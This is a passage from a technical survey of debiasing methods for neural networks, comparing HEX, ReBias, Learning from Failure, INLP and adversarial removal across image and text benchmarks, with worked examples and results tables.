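BCE is binary cross-entropy, P is the list of predicted scores, and A is the list of correct scores. The second term trains the network to score every answer zero, including the correct one. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%, higher than RUBi and both adversaries and level with Learned-Mixin. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 78.0%.

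Shrestha and colleagues did not run this comparison on the adversaries or the ensembles, so those methods may still work as intended. But a gain of ten points or less on VQA-CP is not enough to show that they do, since a method that captures no bias can achieve the same gain. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy as well as test accuracy, because a network that had learned to use the image should do well on both.

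## HEX against methods that train a small or deliberately biased model

A photograph does not come in separate parts, as a question paired with an image does, so a designer who wants a model of an image bias usually has to constrain the model or its training instead of removing part of the input. ReBias trains a small-capacity model on the intended task. The model is too limited to learn the task fully, so it picks up the bias. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a full-sized network with a loss that favours easy examples. The papers that introduced these two methods also tested HEX, which usually did worse than ordinary training.

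### The bias models in ReBias

ReBias limits its bias model by using small convolution kernels, the windows through which a network processes an image. For digits on coloured backgrounds, Bahng and colleagues use a four-layer main model with 7 × 7 kernels and a bias model with 1 × 1 kernels. The bias model processes each pixel separately and averages the results, so it can measure colour but not shape. For ordinary photographs, the main model is a ResNet-18, whose outputs can depend on an area 435 pixels wide, and the bias model is a BagNet-18, limited to 43 pixels. For video, the bias model processes each frame separately, so it can recognise a swimming pool but not a swimmer's movement.

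Bahng and colleagues state two conditions for a good class of bias models, G. Here B is the bias feature, X is the input, and S is the signal, the evidence the answer should be based on.

- Recall: however B and X are related, some model g in G captures the bias, so that g(X) ≈ p(B | X).
- Precision: for every g in G, g(X) is independent of S given B. Once the bias feature is known, the model's output reveals nothing more about the signal.

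The 1 × 1 network comes close to meeting both conditions. When at least 99% of the training images are bias-aligned, its in-distribution accuracy is 100% and its unbiased accuracy is 10%, which is chance level for ten digits. When Chakraborty and Das (2021) lowered the share of aligned images to 85% in *RC2020 Report*, a reproduction study of ReBias, the network's unbiased accuracy rose to 15.5%. It had therefore learned something about the digits, perhaps because a 1 covers fewer pixels than an 8.

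BagNet-18 is further from the ideal. It correctly classifies 67.7% of photographs in a nine-class version of ImageNet, and some of the local evidence it uses is surely legitimate.

### Measuring dependence with HSIC

ReBias trains the main model f so that its outputs are as independent as possible of those of the bias model g. Removing only correlation would not be enough. For example, if a variable is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, its square is uncorrelated with it but completely determined by it.

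The measure that ReBias uses, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), also detects nonlinear dependence. It compares which images the two models treat as similar:

1. For every pair of images in the minibatch, compute how similar f's two outputs are, on a scale from 0 (very different) to 1 (identical). This gives a table K.
2. Do the same for g, which gives a table L.
3. Subtract the average similarity from each table, so that unusually similar pairs have positive entries and unusually different pairs have negative ones.
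4. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products.

For m images, the simplest estimate is

HSIC = (1/(m − 1)²) Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ

where the tildes mark the tables after step 3. ReBias trains with a version that corrects for the size of the minibatch. With the similarity function that Bahng and colleagues chose, the exact HSIC is zero if and only if the two outputs are independent.

Suppose there are four images, a 3 on red, a 3 on blue, a 7 on red and a 7 on blue, and g gives identical outputs for images of the same colour and very different outputs for images of different colours. After step 3, every entry in g's table is ½ or −½. If f also groups the images by colour, all 16 products are ¼, and the HSIC is 4/9. If f groups them by digit instead, eight products are ¼ and eight are −¼, so the HSIC is 0.

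Lowering the HSIC therefore pushes f to separate images that g treats as similar and bring together images that g treats as different. Bahng and colleagues also prove that, for linear models with a single output each and normally distributed inputs, independence means that the models' weight vectors are perpendicular, with angles measured relative to the spread of the data. In that case ReBias has much in common with projection.

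The full objective is

min_f { L(f) + λ max_g [HSIC(f, g) − λ_g L(g)] }

where L(f) and L(g) are the models' losses on the task. Training alternates between the two. The bias model g improves at the task while making its outputs as dependent on f's as its limited design allows. The main model f improves at the task while making its outputs less dependent on g's. Mucsányi and colleagues picture this as a chase in which f escapes by using features that no model in G can represent.

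As with gradient reversal, the two goals for f conflict, because a correctly recognised digit also reveals its likely colour. The penalty can only favour shape over colour, and λ determines how much accuracy f may lose as a result. Bahng and colleagues set both λ and λ_g to 1 throughout.

### A full-sized bias model in LfF

*Learning from Failure* (LfF) starts from the observation that a bias does harm only when it is easier to learn than the task. It shows this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour. When the task was to recognise the digit and 99% of the training images had their digit's usual colour, unbiased accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. When the task was to recognise the colour and the digit was the bias feature, unbiased accuracy was 99.97%, even though the correlation was equally strong.

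A harmful bias also shows up in the training loss. The loss on bias-aligned examples quickly falls to almost zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rises at first and falls only later.

LfF exploits this by training two networks of the same design at once. The bias model uses the generalized cross-entropy loss

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that the model gives to the right label and q is a number between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. At q = 0.7, the value used in the experiments, the multiplier is 0.93 if p is 0.9 but only 0.20 if p is 0.1. The model therefore reinforces what it already gets right, mostly on bias-aligned examples, and learns little from the others.

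The main model trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example has the weight

W(x) = CE_B(x) / (CE_B(x) + CE_D(x))

where CE_B is the bias model's loss on the example and CE_D is the main model's. Suppose that early in training a bias-aligned image has losses of 0.05 and 0.45. Its weight is 0.1. A bias-conflicting image with losses of 4 and 1 has a weight of 0.8. An example's weighted loss can never exceed the bias model's own loss on it, so an image that the bias model finds easy hardly affects the main model.

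The unusual loss is essential. When *Learning from Failure* trained the bias model with ordinary cross-entropy instead, the main model's unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, about the same as plain training. An ordinary network learns some of the real task as well as the bias, so its errors don't reliably identify the bias-conflicting examples. Replacing the weighting with the mask from RUBi also lowered accuracy, to 52.4%.

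### Small bias models for language

Natural language processing researchers have used limited models in the same way. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) describes a method by Sanh and colleagues that trains TinyBERT, a much smaller relative of BERT, and relies on its small size to limit what it learns to the bias. Utama and colleagues instead use a bias model as large as BERT but train it on a small part of the data. Clark and colleagues train a small and a large model together in a mixed-capacity ensemble, so that the small one learns the simpler patterns.

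The bias model's predictions can then enter a product of experts, as a hypothesis-only model's do, or they can weight the main model's loss. Debiased focal loss does the latter:

L = −(1 − p_b)^γ log p_m

p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the bias model and the main model give to the right label, and γ controls how strong the weighting is. At γ = 2, an example with p_b = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01 and one with p_b = 0.1 has a weight of 0.81. The method doesn't require anyone to specify whether the bias lies in the hypothesis, in particular words or in the overlap between two sentences.

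### Coloured backgrounds

Bahng and colleagues built Biased MNIST from handwritten digits by giving each of the ten digits its own background colour, which appears with a chosen probability. For HEX, they used the trainable gray-level module (NGLCM) instead of the 1 × 1 bias model. They used the 1 × 1 model for RUBi and Learned-Mixin +H, since the images come with no question from which to predict the answer.

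| Bias-aligned training images | Plain | HEX | Learned-Mixin +H | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4 | 10.8 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 22.7 |
| 99.7% | 33.4 | 16.6 | 50.2 | 43.0 | 64.2 |
| 99.5% | 72.1 | 19.7 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 76.0 |
| 99% | 89.1 | 24.7 | 88.3 | 93.6 | 88.1 |
| Average unbiased accuracy | 51.2 | 18.0 | 57.2 | 60.2 | 62.7 |
| Average in-distribution accuracy | 100 | 74.1 | 15.2 | 99.7 | 100 |

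HEX has by far the lowest average unbiased accuracy and loses a quarter of its in-distribution accuracy. The network still followed colour. At 99.9% alignment, its two scores imply that it classified about 71% of bias-aligned images correctly but only 4% of bias-conflicting ones.

ReBias has the best average, but RUBi beats it at 99.5% and 99%, and plain training also beats it at 99%. Learned-Mixin +H has the opposite problem to plain training. It learned to avoid the digit that the colour suggests, as its in-distribution accuracy of 15.2% shows.

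Chakraborty and Das reran the published code and got similar results for ReBias, but some of their other results differed. At 99.5% alignment, RUBi scored 65.8%, compared with 90.4% originally. At 99.7%, plain training scored 48.6%, compared with an original average of 33.4% that had varied widely between runs. Across the four alignment levels, their results averaged 61.6% for ReBias, 55.0% for plain training and 49.0% for RUBi.

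They also tested weaker biases. With 98% of the training images aligned with the bias, plain training reached 93.6% and ReBias 93.5%. With 90% aligned, the scores were 98.1% and 97.9%. On this dataset, ReBias helps only when fewer than 1% of the training images conflict with the bias.

### Coloured digits and corrupted photographs

*Learning from Failure* compared LfF with HEX on Colored MNIST and two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10. In its version of Colored MNIST, the digit itself is coloured, and the shade varies randomly. Corrupted CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and each class usually has its own type of corruption. The first version uses snow, frost, fog, JPEG compression and six other effects. The second uses four kinds of noise, five kinds of blur and the unaltered image.

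The table gives unbiased accuracy:

| Dataset | Bias-aligned training images | Plain | HEX | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 77.63 | 70.44 | 85.39 |
| | 98% | 62.29 | 62.03 | 80.48 |
| | 99% | 50.34 | 51.99 | 74.01 |
| | 99.5% | 35.34 | 41.38 | 63.39 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 95% | 45.24 | 21.74 | 59.95 |
| | 99.5% | 17.93 | 15.39 | 31.66 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | 95% | 41.27 | 19.25 | 58.57 |
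| | 99.5% | 17.37 | 13.63 | 34.11 |

On Colored MNIST, HEX scores six points higher than plain training under the strongest bias but seven points lower under the weakest. On both versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10, it does worse than plain training at every level of bias. LfF leads throughout this table, and in most of these tests it also beats Group DRO, which uses bias labels to improve accuracy on the worst-performing group.

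*Learning from Failure* also reports accuracy on bias-conflicting images alone. Bias-aligned images make up a tenth of the unbiased test set, so the two figures together give the accuracy on those as well. For the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, with 95% of the training images aligned, the results are:

| Training | Bias-aligned test images | Bias-conflicting test images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98% | 39% |
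| HEX | 91% | 14% |
| LfF | 63% | 60% |

LfF is about equally accurate on both groups, as a network that ignored the corruption would be, but its accuracy drops sharply on bias-aligned images, where the corruption reliably predicts the label. HEX widens the accuracy gap between the groups. Its network kept relying on the corruption and became much worse at recognising the objects.

In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) found the same order in another comparison on Corrupted CIFAR-10. With 99% of the training images aligned, plain training scored 25.8%, HEX 14.8%, ReBias 25.7% and LfF 33.1%.

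### How fair the tests are to HEX

The colour experiments put HEX at a disadvantage. Its module counts pairs of gray levels, so it cannot distinguish two colours of the same brightness, whereas Bahng and colleagues designed the 1 × 1 bias model to detect colour and little else. HEX's low score on Biased MNIST is partly due to its bias extractor, which a designer who knew that the bias was colour would not have chosen.

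A module that captured nothing relevant should leave HEX behaving like an ordinary network, so poor detection alone doesn't explain why HEX did so much worse than plain training. The module may have captured the backgrounds through their brightness. A plain background fills most of the image, so its gray level dominates the co-occurrence matrix. If that gray level predicts nearly every label, the regression removes nearly all of the score, as in the example where texture and label coincide, and leaves the network little to learn from.

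Corrupted CIFAR-10 is a fairer test of HEX because noise and blur directly change how neighbouring pixels differ, which is what the module measures. HEX still fails as badly on the second version as on the first. Small minibatches don't explain the failure, since *Learning from Failure* used minibatches of 256 images for ten classes. HEX's scores on the first version also vary by less than a point between runs, so unstable training is an unlikely cause. HEX doesn't always do badly on small photographs, either. In later tests by Wang and colleagues, it roughly matched a plain network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10. HEX seems to fail when texture predicts the label almost perfectly.

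These comparisons all came from teams promoting a rival method, who had no stake in making HEX work well. Wang and colleagues had found HEX stable on faces as the correlation with the background grew. HEX might have done better here with a different training schedule, such as the ones they devised to keep the module from collapsing.

Texture in real photographs would be the most natural test for HEX. Bahng and colleagues ran such a test on nine ImageNet classes, but their results do not include HEX. They grouped the images into nine texture clusters and averaged accuracy over the combinations of cluster and class, so that unusual combinations counted as much as common ones. ReBias raised this average, an approximate measure of unbiased accuracy, from 88.8% to 90.5%, but the standard error of the ReBias figure is 1.7 points, as large as the gain. The improvement was clearer on ImageNet-A,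 a set of photographs that ordinary networks misclassify, where accuracy rose from 24.9% to 29.6%.

HEX is also absent from the video experiment, where its gray-level texture module would have been an odd choice. Bahng and colleagues trained on ordinary videos of ten actions and tested on a mime artist performing the same actions without the usual surroundings. ReBias raised accuracy from 18.9% to 22.4%, while RUBi and Learned-Mixin +H lowered it to 13.4% and 11.4%.

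Chakraborty and Das could not supply the missing HEX results because the code for HEX in these settings was not public. They also could not reproduce the ImageNet result for ReBias. Their hardware limited them to minibatches of 16 images instead of 128, and training broke down after the first epoch. Bahng and colleagues confirmed to them that HSIC, like HEX, needs large minibatches.

### What the rivals assume

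HEX requires a bias that a gray-level texture module can measure. ReBias instead assumes that a model confined to small patches or single frames can detect the bias. If the bias were the overall shape of an object, such a model would miss it, and the designer would have to limit the model in some other way that separates the bias from the task.

LfF needs no particular architecture, but it assumes that the network learns the bias before the task. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that if colour were the task and the digit were the bias, LfF would treat colour as the bias. Methods that train a small language model carry the same risk, since the easiest pattern to learn in a text may be a legitimate one.

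An example can be hard to learn for reasons other than conflicting with the bias. *Learning from Failure* notes that networks learn randomly labelled examples late, as they do bias-conflicting ones. LfF would therefore tend to give mislabelled examples high weights too.

Some datasets have more than one bias, and LfF may then exchange one for another. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, list results for digits whose backgrounds have one colour on the left and another on the right, both correlated with the digit:

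| Training | Both colours aligned | Only left aligned | Only right aligned | Neither aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100.0% | 97.2% | 30.3% | 5.2% |
| LfF | 99.6% | 4.7% | 98.6% | 5.1% |

The plain network relies on the left colour. With LfF, the main model relies on the right colour instead, and it is no better than the plain network at recognising digits when both colours are misleading.

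LfF also needs enough bias-conflicting examples to learn from. Lee and colleagues tested this on Corrupted CIFAR-10 by varying how many different bias-conflicting images were available and how often training used them. Accuracy was 33.1% when these images filled half of every minibatch but made up only 1% of the dataset, and 36.7% when they filled just 1% of each minibatch but made up 5% of the dataset. Repeating a few images encourages the network to memorise them.

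Their own method addresses this by recombining task and bias features. It trains one encoder for the task and another for the bias, using LfF's weights, then swaps the bias vectors between images, so the representation of a bias-aligned image can acquire the bias of a different class. With 99% of the training images bias-aligned, it reached 36.5% accuracy, compared with 33.1% for LfF.

LfF's results also vary between studies. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) reran LfF's released code on Colored MNIST and found low accuracy on bias-aligned images, which lowered unbiased accuracy. On a more realistic dataset of six actions in unusual places, *Learning from Failure* reports 63.0% for LfF, 59.7% for ReBias and 51.9% for plain training.

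### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have raised the scores on these benchmarks considerably, though the best of them use bias labels, which ReBias and LfF don't need. *BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues) trains a classifier to predict the bias feature, or uses its labels directly, and adds the resulting vector b to the main model's representation h during training. The final layer can then get the bias from b, so the encoder is less likely to learn it in h. BAdd then removes b and retrains only the final layer on h. This resembles the variant of HEX that keeps the texture module but drops the projection.

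De Moura Matos and colleagues start from an ordinary biased network and search for a part of it that relies less on the bias. Their method, BISE, learns which neurons or filters to delete and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. An auxiliary classifier predicts the bias label from the representation, and the search penalises the bias information this classifier finds. BISE also gives more weight to rare combinations of label and bias. With ten classes and 99% of the images bias-aligned, each bias-conflicting image counts about 890 times as much as an aligned one. The remaining network can then be trained further.

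The next table gives unbiased accuracy. The BISE figures include the further training and come from De Moura Matos and colleagues. The other figures come from Sarridis and colleagues.

| Method | Needs bias labels | Biased MNIST, 99.5% aligned | Biased MNIST, 99.7% aligned | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 95% aligned | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 99.5% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 79.5 | 62.5 | 39.4 | 23.1 |
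| ReBias | No | 75.4 | 65.8 | 43.4 | 22.3 |
| LfF | No | 90.3 | 63.7 | 50.3 | 28.6 |
| BISE | Yes | 96.3 | 95.9 | 57.2 | 34.2 |
| BAdd | Yes | 97.3 | 96.3 | 59.5 | 35.7 |

LfF's score of 63.7% on Biased MNIST has a standard deviation of about 20 points, so some runs must have scored far higher than others. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 95% alignment, LfF scores almost ten points lower here than in its own paper. Plain training also scores lower here, so LfF's gains over plain training differ less between the two papers than its scores do.

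Sarridis and colleagues also tested Learning Not to Learn, which uses bias labels to train the main model against an adversary. Even with these labels, it scored 72.5% and 57.2% in the two Biased MNIST columns, lower than plain training in both. It beat plain training only when 99.9% of the images were aligned, by 18.2% to 11.8%.

De Moura Matos and colleagues tested the two components of BISE separately and together on Biased MNIST with 99% alignment. Without either, the search reached 91.9% accuracy. The weighting alone raised this to 96.0%, while the penalty on bias information alone lowered it to 91.1%. Using both gave 96.1%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the weighting, though the penalty allowed the search to delete more of the network.

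HEX still scores poorly in the newer comparisons. De Moura Matos and colleagues list it at between 13.9% and 16.0% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, below every other method. Their figure for 99% alignment is identical to the one from Lee and colleagues, so they probably reprinted the old result rather than running a new test. Reprinting can also introduce mistakes. In the same paper, RUBi's scores on Biased MNIST at 99.5% and 99.7% alignment are swapped compared with those that Bahng and colleagues published.

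### Better answers from a more biased representation

Ensemble and weighting methods mostly aim only to change a model's answers. Mendelson and Belinkov tested how these methods affect BERT's representation. They trained BERT for natural language inference in several ways, froze it, and fitted a linear probe to detect word overlap, here meaning that every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise.

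The probe's accuracy is one measure of how easily it can extract the bias. Another is compression:

C = L_uniform / L_online

L_uniform is the number of bits needed to transmit the probe's labels without using the representation. L_online is the number needed when the receiver fits the probe to the labels received so far and uses it to predict the next ones. For 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels, L_uniform is 1,000 bits. If L_online is 250 bits, C is 4. C is higher when the probe can learn the bias from the representation with fewer examples.

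The table compares these measures with accuracy on the HANS examples where overlap suggests the wrong answer. Each bias model was either a TinyBERT or a model given hand-chosen bias features.

| Training | HANS accuracy | Probe accuracy | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.9% | 88.8% | 3.2 |
| Product of experts, chosen features | 65.3% | 91.7% | 4.0 |
| Debiased focal loss, chosen features | 67.4% | 92.6% | 4.0 |
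| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 74.0% | 93.0% | 4.9 |

The small bias model helped the main model most, even though it was given no information about word overlap. But as the main model's answers improved, word overlap became easier to extract. The pattern was similar for hypotheses that repeat part of the premise in order, where debiased focal loss with TinyBERT raised HANS accuracy from 6.5% to 57.6% and compression from 3.2 to 4.7.

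The probing data contained equal numbers of examples with and without the bias feature, and Mendelson and Belinkov saw the same trends for each task label separately, so the link between overlap and entailment does not fully explain the result. One plausible explanation is that a model has to recognise overlapping sentences to treat them differently. HANS accuracy shows that the model draws the wrong conclusion from overlap less often, but a new classifier trained on the same representation could easily do so again.

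*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) found the same effect on two inference datasets and one fact-checking dataset. Every earlier method it tested made biases easier to extract than ordinary training did, whereas its own method, DCT, which acts directly on the representation, made them harder.

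## Gender, race and negation in text classifiers

Mendelson and Belinkov fitted a linear probe to BERT's representation to measure how easily a bias could be extracted from it. A probe can also serve as the bias extractor. Researchers label each training text with the bias feature, such as the gender of the person in a biography, and train the probe to predict that label from the main model's representation. They then use an adversarial loss or a projection to try to make the prediction fail. The weakness is that the probe can use anything in the representation that helps it predict the label, including information the task needs.

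### What the adversary misses

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested gradient reversal on tweets. Their main model predicted either a tweet's sentiment, judged by its emojis, or whether it mentioned another user. The bias label was the author's gender, age or race, with race inferred from location and dialect. Both values of every label were equally common, so chance accuracy was 50%.

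During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which suggested that the bias was gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, with the same design as the adversary and the same tweets.

| Task and bias feature | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, adversary | Bias recovered, no adversary | Bias recovered, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
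| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed some of the information, but the fresh classifier beat chance in all four cases. It recovered race from the sentiment model 59.7% of the time on tweets held out from the adversarial training. The fresh classifier probably did better than the adversary because the encoder is trained only against the adversary's current weights, which keep changing, whereas the fresh classifier trains on fixed representations.

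Stronger adversaries did not always help. Training five adversaries together reduced the recovery of race from the sentiment model to 54.8%, but with ten the main model could not learn its task. Raising λ to 5 also left sentiment accuracy at chance. When most of the text for each sentiment came from one racial group, the fresh classifier recovered race 73.5% of the time without an adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five.

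### Removing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the adversary with repeated projections. The null space of a linear classifier is the set of directions that have no effect on its score. Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), moves every representation into the null space of a probe, then looks for another probe that still works:

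1. Fit a linear probe that predicts the bias label, and scale its weights to a vector w of length 1.
2. Delete the component along w from every representation, using the projection I − wwᵀ.
3. Fit a new probe to the projected representations and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Keep the encoder and the combined projection fixed, and retrain the main model's final layer on the result.

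Unlike HEX, INLP edits each text's representation separately, so it works the same way at test time.

Ravfogel and colleagues repeat the projection because several directions can each encode part of the bias. In GloVe, a set of vectors for individual words, a linear classifier could separate male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After INLP removed ten directions, the classifier's accuracy fell to 54.4%. Removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she", only lowered it to 80.7%. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier was 49.3% accurate, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time.

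They also applied INLP to a classifier that predicts people's professions from 393,423 web biographies. For each profession, they measured bias as the gap between the share of men and the share of women whom the classifier identified correctly. With BERT representations, INLP with 300 probes reduced the typical gap from 0.184 to 0.095, but also reduced accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%.

On tweets, they varied the link between race and sentiment:

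| Share of happy tweets by Black authors | Accuracy before | Accuracy after INLP | Gap before | Gap after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Some loss of accuracy is expected in the lower rows, because the original classifier probably gained from using race. But 67% is well below the 76% that the classifier reached when race didn't help, so INLP seems to have also removed information about sentiment.

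### Why a gender probe tilts towards profession

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, explain how this damage can arise. They prove that a probe for gender may use profession even when gender features alone would give it 100% accuracy.

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The first is positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and the second is positive for men and negative for women. Typical male surgeons are at (1, 1), female nurses at (−1, −1), male nurses at (−1, 2) and female surgeons at (1, −2). A fair profession classifier uses only the first number, and an ideal gender probe would use only the second.

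However, the proof assumes a max-margin classifier, which uses the dividing line that is farthest from its nearest examples. That distance is the margin. The ideal probe has a margin of 1, set by the male surgeons and female nurses. A probe with weights (0.45, 0.89) also classifies everyone correctly, and its margin is 1.34. Tilting the line this way increases its distance from the two nearest groups, because their profession agrees with their gender. It brings the other two groups closer, but they were far enough away that the margin still grows.

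Tilting the weight vector slightly toward profession always helps in this situation. Reducing the weight on gender from 1 to 0.99 allows a weight of 0.14 on profession without lengthening the vector. For a male surgeon at (1, 1), gender then contributes 0.01 less to the score and profession contributes 0.14 more.

The argument depends on which examples lie near the line, not directly on how many there are of each kind. But when most surgeons are men and most nurses are women, most of the examples near the line are likely to be male surgeons and female nurses.

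Deleting the tilted direction has the following effect:

| Biography | Before | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 1) | (0.4, −0.2) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0.2) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 2) | (−1.6, 0.8) |
| Female surgeon | (1, −2) | (1.6, −0.8) |
| Male surgeon, strongly gendered text | (1, 3) | (−0.4, 0.2) |

The first number is now 0.8 times the old profession number minus 0.4 times the old gender number. The fair classifier still uses only the first number, so it gives female surgeons four times the score of typical male surgeons. It also misclassifies the male surgeon in the last row as a nurse. No classifier could correct this, because his representation is now identical to that of a female nurse.

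Another round of INLP removes the information about profession too. After one projection, all the biographies lie on a single line, with surgeons mostly at one end and nurses at the other. If 700 of 800 biographies describe typical male surgeons or typical female nurses, a new probe can predict gender from profession with 87.5% accuracy. INLP then removes that line as well, which leaves every biography at (0, 0).

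### The theorems and their assumptions

The result about probes rests on these conditions:

- The encoder is frozen, and its output is centred on zero.
- Task features and bias features occupy separate parts of the representation.
- The bias features alone allow a linear probe to predict the bias label perfectly.
- Among the examples nearest to the ideal probe's boundary, the task features also separate the two bias labels.
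- The probe maximises its margin. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it trains for long enough.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with such a probe, the first step of INLP damages the task features and later projections cannot repair them. If the probe uses both kinds of feature, the projection mixes them, as in the table. If the probe uses only task features, the projection damages those and leaves the bias untouched. Every projection along a new direction also shortens the representation, so enough projections can reduce it to zero.

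Ravfogel and colleagues partly addressed this problem in their experiments with tweets and biographies by fitting each probe to examples from a single, randomly chosen task class. Among surgeons alone, for example, profession gives little information about gender, so the probe is less likely to rely on it. Kumar and colleagues fitted the probe they used as a clean reference in the same way. But restricting the examples this way did not prevent the large loss of accuracy on tweets when race and sentiment were strongly linked.

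The theorem on adversarial removal covers a frozen encoder followed by a trainable linear layer, which feeds one linear classifier for the task and another for the bias. It assumes that the task features alone can predict the task label, and the bias features the bias label. It also assumes that the bias features separate the task labels among the examples nearest the boundary of a clean task classifier, one that doesn't use the bias features. Under these conditions, some setting of the linear layer uses the bias features and gives the task classifier a larger margin than a clean layer would, while the bias classifier is equally accurate with either layer.

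In a simple example, four biographies are equally common: a male surgeon at (1, 1), a female nurse at (−1, −1), a male nurse at (−3, 1) and a female surgeon at (3, −1). The second number encodes gender. A clean layer passes on only the first number, which gives the task classifier a margin of 1. A tilted layer passes on 0.8 times the first number plus 0.6 times the second, giving scores of 1.4, −1.4, −1.8 and 1.8. With its cutoff at zero, the adversary predicts gender correctly half the time with either layer. But the tilted layer has a margin of 1.4, so training for the task favours it. Its output also depends on gender, since changing the male surgeon's second number from 1 to −1 would lower his score from 1.4 to 0.2.

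The full adversarial objective might still favour the clean layer, because it depends on the adversary's loss as well as its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues rule this out under two more assumptions. First, the task and bias labels must agree on the examples nearest to the clean task classifier's boundary. Second, the bias features of those examples must predict the task label more strongly than the bias features of the examples nearest to the adversary's boundary predict the bias label. This part of the theorem therefore applies to fewer cases than the claim that a misleading solution exists.

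### Starting from a clean classifier

These assumptions are too strict for real networks, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without them. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Bias feature |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does the hypothesis contradict the premise? | Negation words such as "nobody" and "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Did the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
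| Twitter-AAE | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race |
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Length of the sentence |

For the first three, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They created versions of each dataset with different values of κ, the share of bias-aligned examples. At κ = 0.5, the task and bias labels are unrelated.

Nobody knows exactly which features an ordinary network uses, so it is hard to tell whether a method has removed the right ones. Kumar and colleagues therefore started with a clean classifier, trained only on examples with the same bias label, such as sentences without negation. This classifier had no opportunity to learn the bias, so a good removal method should not change its predictions.

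INLP failed this test. On MultiNLI, it eventually reduced the clean classifier to random guessing at every value of κ above 0.5. On both Twitter datasets, accuracy ended below 60% at those values. On the synthetic text, accuracy fell to 50% for every κ, and faster when the correlation was stronger. The final layer stayed frozen in these experiments. Retraining it, as Ravfogel and colleagues do, could correct for some of the mixing but could not restore deleted information.

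Stopping early avoids this collapse, and one suggested rule is to stop when task accuracy starts to drop. On the synthetic text, Kumar and colleagues measured how much a classifier relied on sentence length by changing the length and recording how far the predicted probability moved. At κ = 0.8, accuracy began to drop around the seventh projection. By then, changing the length moved the prediction by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any projection, so stopping there would have left the classifier more biased than the original.

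Nobody can change the race of a tweet's author so easily, so for real data they propose a spuriousness score:

ψ = |1 − A / A*|

A is the classifier's accuracy on bias-conflicting examples, and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples. If a clean classifier gets 80% of them right and the classifier under test gets 60%, the score is 0.25. On the synthetic text, the score correlated with the direct measurement at 0.83.

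The score also rises when a classifier becomes less accurate overall. If A* is 90%, a classifier that guesses at random scores 0.44 even though it doesn't use the bias. The score is therefore most informative when accuracy on bias-aligned examples has not dropped.

Adversarial removal did somewhat better than INLP on MultiNLI. It lowered the spuriousness score compared with ordinary training at every κ, but the score stayed well above zero, even though Kumar and colleagues had chosen the adversary's strength to remove as much of the bias as possible. It did not significantly reduce the score on the Twitter datasets. On the synthetic text, adversarial training gave a nonzero score, while ordinary training gave zero. When Kumar and colleagues applied the adversary to a clean classifier, the spuriousness score rose after the first few rounds of training.

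### Recoverable and used

Elazar and Goldberg treat a bias as removed only if no classifier can recover it from the representation. If no possible classifier could recover it, the main model could not use it either. But the main model does not necessarily use a bias that a classifier can recover. For example, a representation can contain an author's gender in a direction that the final layer ignores. Kumar and colleagues therefore object that recovering the bias with a classifier does not prove that adversarial removal has failed.

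Probing the adversarially trained MultiNLI model gave an ambiguous result. The probe's accuracy at detecting negation fell only to about κ, not to 50%. A probe could reach the same accuracy on a representation with no trace of negation by predicting negation from contradiction, just as an adversary could predict the background from the animal. The spuriousness score was needed to show that the model still relied on negation to some extent. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this ambiguity by testing their fresh classifier on balanced data, but they still measured only what the classifier could recover.

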